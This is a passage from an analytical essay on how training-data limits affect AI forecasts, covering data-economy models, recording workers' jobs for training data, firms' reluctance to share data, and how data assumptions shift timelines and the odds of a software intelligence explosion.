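where t is time. If η is 0.2, as in most of Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, each halving of the human share takes 16 times as long as all the time before it, give or take. More exactly, if people did 10 per cent of tasks after 10 years, they would do 5 per cent after 160 years. If η is 0.5, they would do 5 per cent after 20 years. People keep these tasks because capital is worth more elsewhere, even where AI is able to do them. The early phase can still be fast. In one simulation, automation rises steeply and slows only when AI does about 95 per cent of tasks.

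The slow end disappears when the economy can build more capital, such as data centres and robots. Farboodi and colleagues show this for an economy in which all tasks are alike. Once AI does all the work, output is proportional to capital multiplied by D^η. Suppose capital produces half its own value each year, the economy invests 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out. The capital stock then grows by 5 per cent a year. Doubling productivity would raise that growth to 15 per cent, and with an η of 0.2 it would take 32 times as much data. But a growing economy produces data faster and faster, and in the equations output becomes infinite within a finite time.

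This result depends on data staying useful forever and productivity having no ceiling. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) makes the opposite assumptions. Its firms use data to predict changing conditions, so old records lose value, and productivity has a ceiling because prediction errors cannot fall below zero. Data then cannot sustain growth unless firms use it for research and development. Which model fits better probably depends on the work, since records of how to lay bricks stay useful for decades but records of what shoppers want may be out of date within a year.

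### Recording people at work

Both models assume that ordinary production generates the data, but most work leaves no record that an AI company can use. Companies could record this work deliberately. In his Forethought article, Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months of recordings would give AI about 300 years of experience in that job. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people and, at $10,000 each, cost $10 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

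Some employers have started recording their employees' work to collect training data for AI. *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (Hadid and Khandekar, 2026) reports that factory workers in India are being asked to film their work with GoPro cameras. According to *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (Token Runner, 2026), Meta told its American staff in April that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens. Staff could not opt out on their work laptops, and more than 1,800 people signed a petition. Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained any model on the recordings, so it is not yet clear from this case how useful such data is.

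Whether 300 years is enough depends on how efficiently AI learns. Davidson's estimate is for the period after an SIE, when he expects AI to need no more data than a person. If a person learns a job in three years, 300 years is plenty. If AI needed 100,000 times as much experience as a person, the low end of today's ratio for text, it would need 300,000 years, and companies would have to record 900,000 people in that job for four months.

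Davidson expects automated researchers to close this gap through better training algorithms, models that learn while they work, synthetic data based on real records, or an entirely new approach. He is unsure whether better training algorithms would be enough on their own. He argues that learning methods transfer well between fields. His example is human learning, which evolution shaped for hunting on the savannah but which people can use to learn string theory.

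In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed objects that AI has no data it could learn most jobs from efficiently. Programmers leave behind their code, but text about most other jobs only describes or comments on the work. He compares training on this text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, making AI as good at programming as it is now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Davidson's plan provides about 640,000 hours per job, less than 1/15,000 of that. Reed's guess assumes current talent and compute, so most of the difference comes from how much better AI would be at learning after an SIE.

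Recording people would create much of the data that Reed says is missing, but it would not show what would have happened if they had acted differently. Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company has data on which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He argues that data on how customers and competitors react to a product does not exist until someone offers the product, so no simulation can supply that data.

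Data from using AI in the economy matters more for surpassing people than for matching them. AI could learn most existing jobs from recordings within a year and still need years of practice in real markets to run a company better than the best executives. Davidson's forecast is about automating existing work and Reed's essay is mainly about superintelligence, so both could be right.

AI systems learn from real-world use more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on the road. It also notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars needed far more experience. A system that learned more efficiently would need fewer hours of driving, but its developer would still have to test it carefully.

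### Firms that refuse to share

Many companies get their advantage over competitors from their private records, so they are reluctant to share them. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Farboodi and Veldkamp model this reluctance by assuming that a firm loses part of its data's value when it sells it. Without this assumption, every firm in the model would sell all its data to every other firm.

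Davidson thinks AI companies could afford to pay for the lost advantage, perhaps with their own shares, because data combined from many firms would be worth far more than each firm earns from it. But a footnote to the Forethought article shows how such deals could fail. In its example, three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company takes $4 because its data is now scarce. Each company would rather hold out for $4 than accept $3. But if one holds out, the other two share $1, less than the $2 they earned together before, so they have no reason to sell either.

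A firm could instead let an AI company train a model on the firm's records for only the firm's use. Davidson finds this more convincing because the firm keeps its advantage, but each model would learn from much less data. A firm with 50 people in a role would need six years to record 300 years of experience. Workers may also resist, and privacy law could cause delays in heavily regulated industries. Davidson expects legal barriers to be modest because firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers.

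Reed thinks owners of data have much more power than they realise. He suggests that AI companies may enter industries themselves, one at a time, to get the records they need. That would avoid negotiations, but building or buying a business in each industry also takes time.

Davidson argues that competition would push reluctant companies to share their records. Once one company in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. Public hospitals, courts and local monopolies face much less of this pressure, so they could hold back their records for longer.

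## How much forecasts change with the data assumption

Changing the data assumption can shift a forecast by a few months or make its target unreachable. The easiest way to see this is to run the same forecast several times, changing only the data term, which describes how training data affects capability and where the data comes from.

### One forecast, four data terms

Suppose a forecaster expects a new capability when effective compute reaches a certain multiple of today's level. Training compute (T) grows fourfold a year and software efficiency (A) grows 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows tenfold. The four data terms are:

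- Data is always sufficient. Developers get all the text that compute-optimal training requires.
- The stock of text is fixed. Developers can use up to ten times as many tokens as today, and after that they can only add parameters. The loss law, with both exponents at 0.35, gives the benefit.
- Compute can produce data at a constant extra cost. Every training run takes 4.3 times as much compute, as it does when the generator is as large as the student and a filter accepts one token in ten.
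- Reinforcement learning (RL) environments grow at their own rate. Each tenfold rise in effective compute requires 3.2 times as many environments, the supply doubles every year, and compute cannot replace missing ones.

The tenfold limit on text is a rough estimate. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov puts the training datasets of two open models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, at 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens. If filters remove four-fifths of that and developers make four passes over the rest, they have 400 trillion tokens to train on, about ten times the size of those datasets.

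With a fixed stock, the result also depends on what software progress improves, so the table has two rows for it.

| Data term | Years to 1,000× | Years to 10,000× | Years to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sufficient | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Fixed stock, software improves only the use of parameters | 3.4 | never | never |
| Fixed stock, half of software progress makes text go further | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
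| Compute-made data at 4.3 times the cost | 3.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Environments double every year | 5.0 | 6.6 | 10.0 |

In the second row, text runs out after two years, when effective compute is 100 times today's level. According to the loss law, unlimited compute beyond that point raises effective compute by at most another factor of 52, so progress stops at about 5,200 times today's level. The forecaster would get little warning, because effective compute reaches the 1,000-fold target only four months late.

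The third row has no ceiling, because better training methods keep raising the value of each token. Growth slows towards 2.5-fold a year, the rate of software progress alone. This holds only as long as researchers keep finding such methods.

The last row makes the harshest assumption about substitution, that extra compute does nothing for a developer who lacks environments. The growth rate of the supply of environments matters just as much. If the supply grew 3.2-fold a year instead of doubling, environments would cause no delay. Doubling is close to the growth in data spending that Will DePue forecasts, but the number of environments could grow faster than spending if AI makes them cheaper to build.

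### The delay from a constant extra cost

In the fourth row, the delay is 0.6 years for every target. To see why, let g be the factor by which effective compute grows each year and M the multiple that the capability requires. Without the extra cost, the target arrives when g^t = M, so t = ln(M)/ln(g). If data makes training c times as expensive, effective compute has to reach cM instead. The difference is

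delay = ln(c)/ln(g)

The delay depends heavily on the growth rate but not on M, so a distant target is delayed no more than a near one. The last column of this table assumes no software progress and 1.4-fold growth, which is Nesov's estimate for compute after companies can no longer increase their spending.

| Cost factor (c) | Delay at 10× a year | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
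| 2 | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 4.3 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 34 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | 10 years |
| 101 | 2.0 years | 4.2 years | 14 years |

A factor of 2 comes from Epoch AI's 2024 study. Its example is a model trained with ten times as much compute as the generator that writes its training text, which makes the model about 3.2 times larger than the generator. To write text good enough for the larger model, the generator reasons step by step and uses ten times its normal compute, or 20N_g operations per token, where N_g is the generator's size. Training on each token takes 6 × 3.2N_g operations, or about 19N_g. Generation and training therefore use nearly equal compute, so the total is about double that of training alone. Epoch AI calls this very speculative. A factor of 101 matches AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, for which generating games took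 roughly 100 times as much compute as training the network.

If the cost factor rises over time, longer forecasts are delayed more. A factor that grows by 50% a year cuts tenfold annual growth to 6.7-fold, which lengthens a four-year forecast to 4.9 years and a six-year forecast to 7.3.

### Forecasts of training runs up to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study treated data as one of four limits on the largest training run that would be possible by 2030.

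| Limit | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computer network | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The study concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would be feasible and that power would be the first limit developers would reach. Its estimate for data has the widest range, mainly because nobody knows how much a language model can learn from images and video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the web's text.

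This uncertainty hardly affects the forecast for 2030. Using all 500 trillion tokens of web text once would support a compute-optimal run of up to 8 × 10^28 operations. A developer who scaled up to 2 × 10^29 operations without more data would use 2.5 times as much compute on the same text. Under the loss law, this would improve the model as much as using 2.3 times as much compute with enough text. The shortfall equals about three weeks of compute growth at fourfold a year. If only 100 trillion tokens were usable, the shortfall would be about a year of growth. The data limit would matter much more after 2030, when the gap between compute and text would keep widening.

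The study projected that developers would run out of web text in about five years, around 2029, if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest runs would have passed 10^27 operations by now. According to Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26, although Nesov thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. A developer that used 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 and increased that fourfold a year would not run out of web text until 2031. Software progress has therefore delayed the shortage for at least some developers.

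Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, repeated the exercise with newer data. Training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and human text could run out before 2030, but the report projected that synthetic data or images and video would fill the gap. It cites DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model that generated trillions of tokens while training on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. Over a year, that is about as much text as Qwen 3's training dataset, though most of it was probably unsuitable for training.

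In effect, the 2025 report replaces the data limit with a need for more compute. But growth in compute may also slow. The report estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI computing capacity. The compute used in training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, so this share roughly doubles each year and would reach 100 per cent around 2031 if these rates continued. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports similar growth in new capacity, with the computing power of chips sold rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

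### A slowdown in compute and text together

Nesov's forecast combines the two limits. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2028, mostly because companies spend more. A 2024 system cost $4 billion to $5 billion. On the same trend, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without further increases in spending, only better chips would add computing power, and growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take 22 years.

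One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year instead, because chip production would keep expanding. Another thought the slowdown would not be obvious until 2031 or 2032, since researchers take time to make full use of larger systems. Nesov's condition also matters, because AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which makes it more likely that spending can keep rising.

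Nesov's estimate of the text shortage is larger than Epoch AI's because he considers sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparse models get better results from the same compute but need more text. A model that uses one parameter in 32 needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, so Nesov raises Meta's figure of 40 tokens per parameter to 240. Trained with 5 × 10^28 operations, such a model would need 1,400 trillion tokens, compared with about 400 trillion for an ordinary model at 20 tokens per parameter.

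Nesov doubts that repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times would work well. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the resulting 1,400 trillion tokens would be worth about 970 trillion new ones. According to the loss law, a model about 1.5 times as large could make up the difference. Training would still process all 1,400 trillion tokens, so the larger model would take about 1.5 times as much compute. Chai and Xiong found that repeated text loses its value faster than this, so Nesov's doubt is reasonable. But a developer could instead train a less sparse model, which gives up some efficiency but needs less text. The shortage would then appear in a forecasting model as slower growth in A.

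Slower growth affects forecasts differently from a constant increase in the resources required. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In their model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 16 months instead of about every four, and every later milestone would take almost four times as long to reach. A lasting data shortage would have a similar effect if it reduced the growth rate of effective compute.

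### Two conditions for an explosion

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion (SIE) depend on whether progress speeds up or slows down, so a small change in one parameter can reverse them. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how close current estimates are to the line between speeding up and slowing down. His model treats AI research as a collection of tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

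An SIE requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that has to be above 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 in his central estimate. This is the returns to software research (r), applied to the compute needed to run AI instead of to train it.

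For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. He then removes the growth that came from larger training runs, allows for how well some tasks can replace others, and gets a ratio of 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different input values. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency fell short, and in 7 per cent only capability did. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an SIE, because it reflects the ranges he chose from weak and conflicting evidence.

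Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an SIE occurs, and the other five inputs together account for 24 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an SIE, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

### How data enters the efficiency estimate

Tadepalli's model has no data term, but better data reduces the compute needed to run AI as well as to train it, so the model's estimate of efficiency growth includes past improvements in data. Half the weight in that estimate goes to the falling price of getting a given score on a science test from open models. Better text, synthetic data and longer training all help a small model match an older, larger one that costs more to run.

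Another sixth of the weight goes to Ho and colleagues' estimate of pretraining efficiency, which also includes better data. By contrast, the slowest of Tadepalli's four estimates comes from experiments by Gundlach's team that compare network designs and training methods. It counts only gains that do not depend on scale. If Tadepalli had used it alone, the efficiency ratio would have been about 0.1 instead of 1.07. The estimate also leaves out algorithms that work better at large scale, so that difference is not all due to data.

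The central ratio is 1.07, so it falls below 1 if more than about 6 per cent of past efficiency growth came from data improvements that developers cannot repeat. The table applies larger shares to Tadepalli's ranges and leaves his other inputs unchanged. The percentages in the last column are approximate.

| Share of efficiency growth that cannot be repeated | Central efficiency ratio | Simulations with an SIE |
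|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.96 | 41% |
| 25% | 0.80 | 27% |
| 38% | 0.66 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 7% |

Nobody has measured which row is right. The 38 per cent figure is a possible share for data in training efficiency, and the share for running costs may differ. Some data improvements may also be repeatable. Tadepalli says researchers have already used up the easy gain from removing duplicated text, but AI could still invent better ways to generate text or build environments.

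If the need for data slowed research by a constant factor, the 49 per cent would not change, because neither ratio depends on the overall speed of research. For example, if generating data left the AI researchers with 1/4.3 of their compute, the λ of 0.3 from Forethought's simulation implies that progress would be about 1.5 times slower throughout. A slowdown that grew as AI improved would lower the efficiency ratio.

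The capability condition has a larger margin, since its central ratio would stay above 1 even if data shortages slowed the growth of time horizons by 70 per cent. However, the model assumes that AI learns research tasks in order of length. If some short tasks need experience that nobody has recorded, longer time horizons would not be enough to automate them.

### Whether compute would stop an explosion first

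Tadepalli leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If a shortage of this compute would prevent an SIE anyway, the data assumption cannot change the outcome. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how well research labour can replace it.

The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This comparison gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that elasticity, an SIE is possible if λ is larger than β, the same condition as in the simplest growth law.

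But as AI models grow, testing an idea at full scale takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured research compute by how many near-frontier experiments it could run. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this case, more AI researchers are of little use without more experiments, and an SIE with fixed compute would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas would get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

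The evidence does not show which version is right. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio, although the two estimates may define training differently. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect the elasticity, but if the true ratio changed over the years, both elasticity estimates could be wrong. The first estimate also fell from above 1 (2.58) to below 1 (0.89) in one check with different compute prices.

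The two bottlenecks are also connected, because many remedies for a data shortage use research compute. Generating text, testing different selections of it and running AI agents in new environments all compete with other experiments for chips. If labour cannot replace experiments, it probably cannot replace this compute either, and a data shortage would make an existing slowdown worse. If labour can replace experiments, λ and β determine whether an SIE happens, and data could change the outcome.

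### Forecasts that barely move and forecasts that reverse

Dates for the next few milestones change little if compute can produce the missing data. At tenfold annual growth, needing 4.3 times as much compute for training would move Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from November 2027 to mid-2028. That shift is much smaller than the gap of more than two years between his median and Lifland's. Lifland had earlier added a year and a half or more to his model's median. At tenfold growth, data alone would justify that addition only if it made training take about 40 times as much compute. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed slower growth of 3.6-fold a year, but needing 4.3 times as much compute would still add only about a year to a median of 2050.

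The length of a takeoff can change even less than its date. In Davidson's 2023 framework, if training is 4.3 times as expensive throughout, takeoff starts and ends later by about the same amount, so its length stays nearly the same. If the extra cost begins only after AI can do 20 per cent of tasks, takeoff lasts about 0.6 years longer at tenfold growth a year. With a hard limit on data, AI could reach 20 per cent of tasks on schedule but never reach 100 per cent.

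Waiting for real-world data would change how an explosion unfolds but might not prevent it. Ord shows that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, which could not happen if every round included two months of waiting for results. Progress could still be faster than exponential, as it is under the equation dA/dt = A log(A), where the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

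Changing the data assumption is most likely to reverse a forecast of a software intelligence explosion if the forecast uses an r only slightly above 1, such as Tadepalli's central estimate. A forecaster who uses an r of 2.9 would still expect an explosion even if developers could not repeat half of past software progress.
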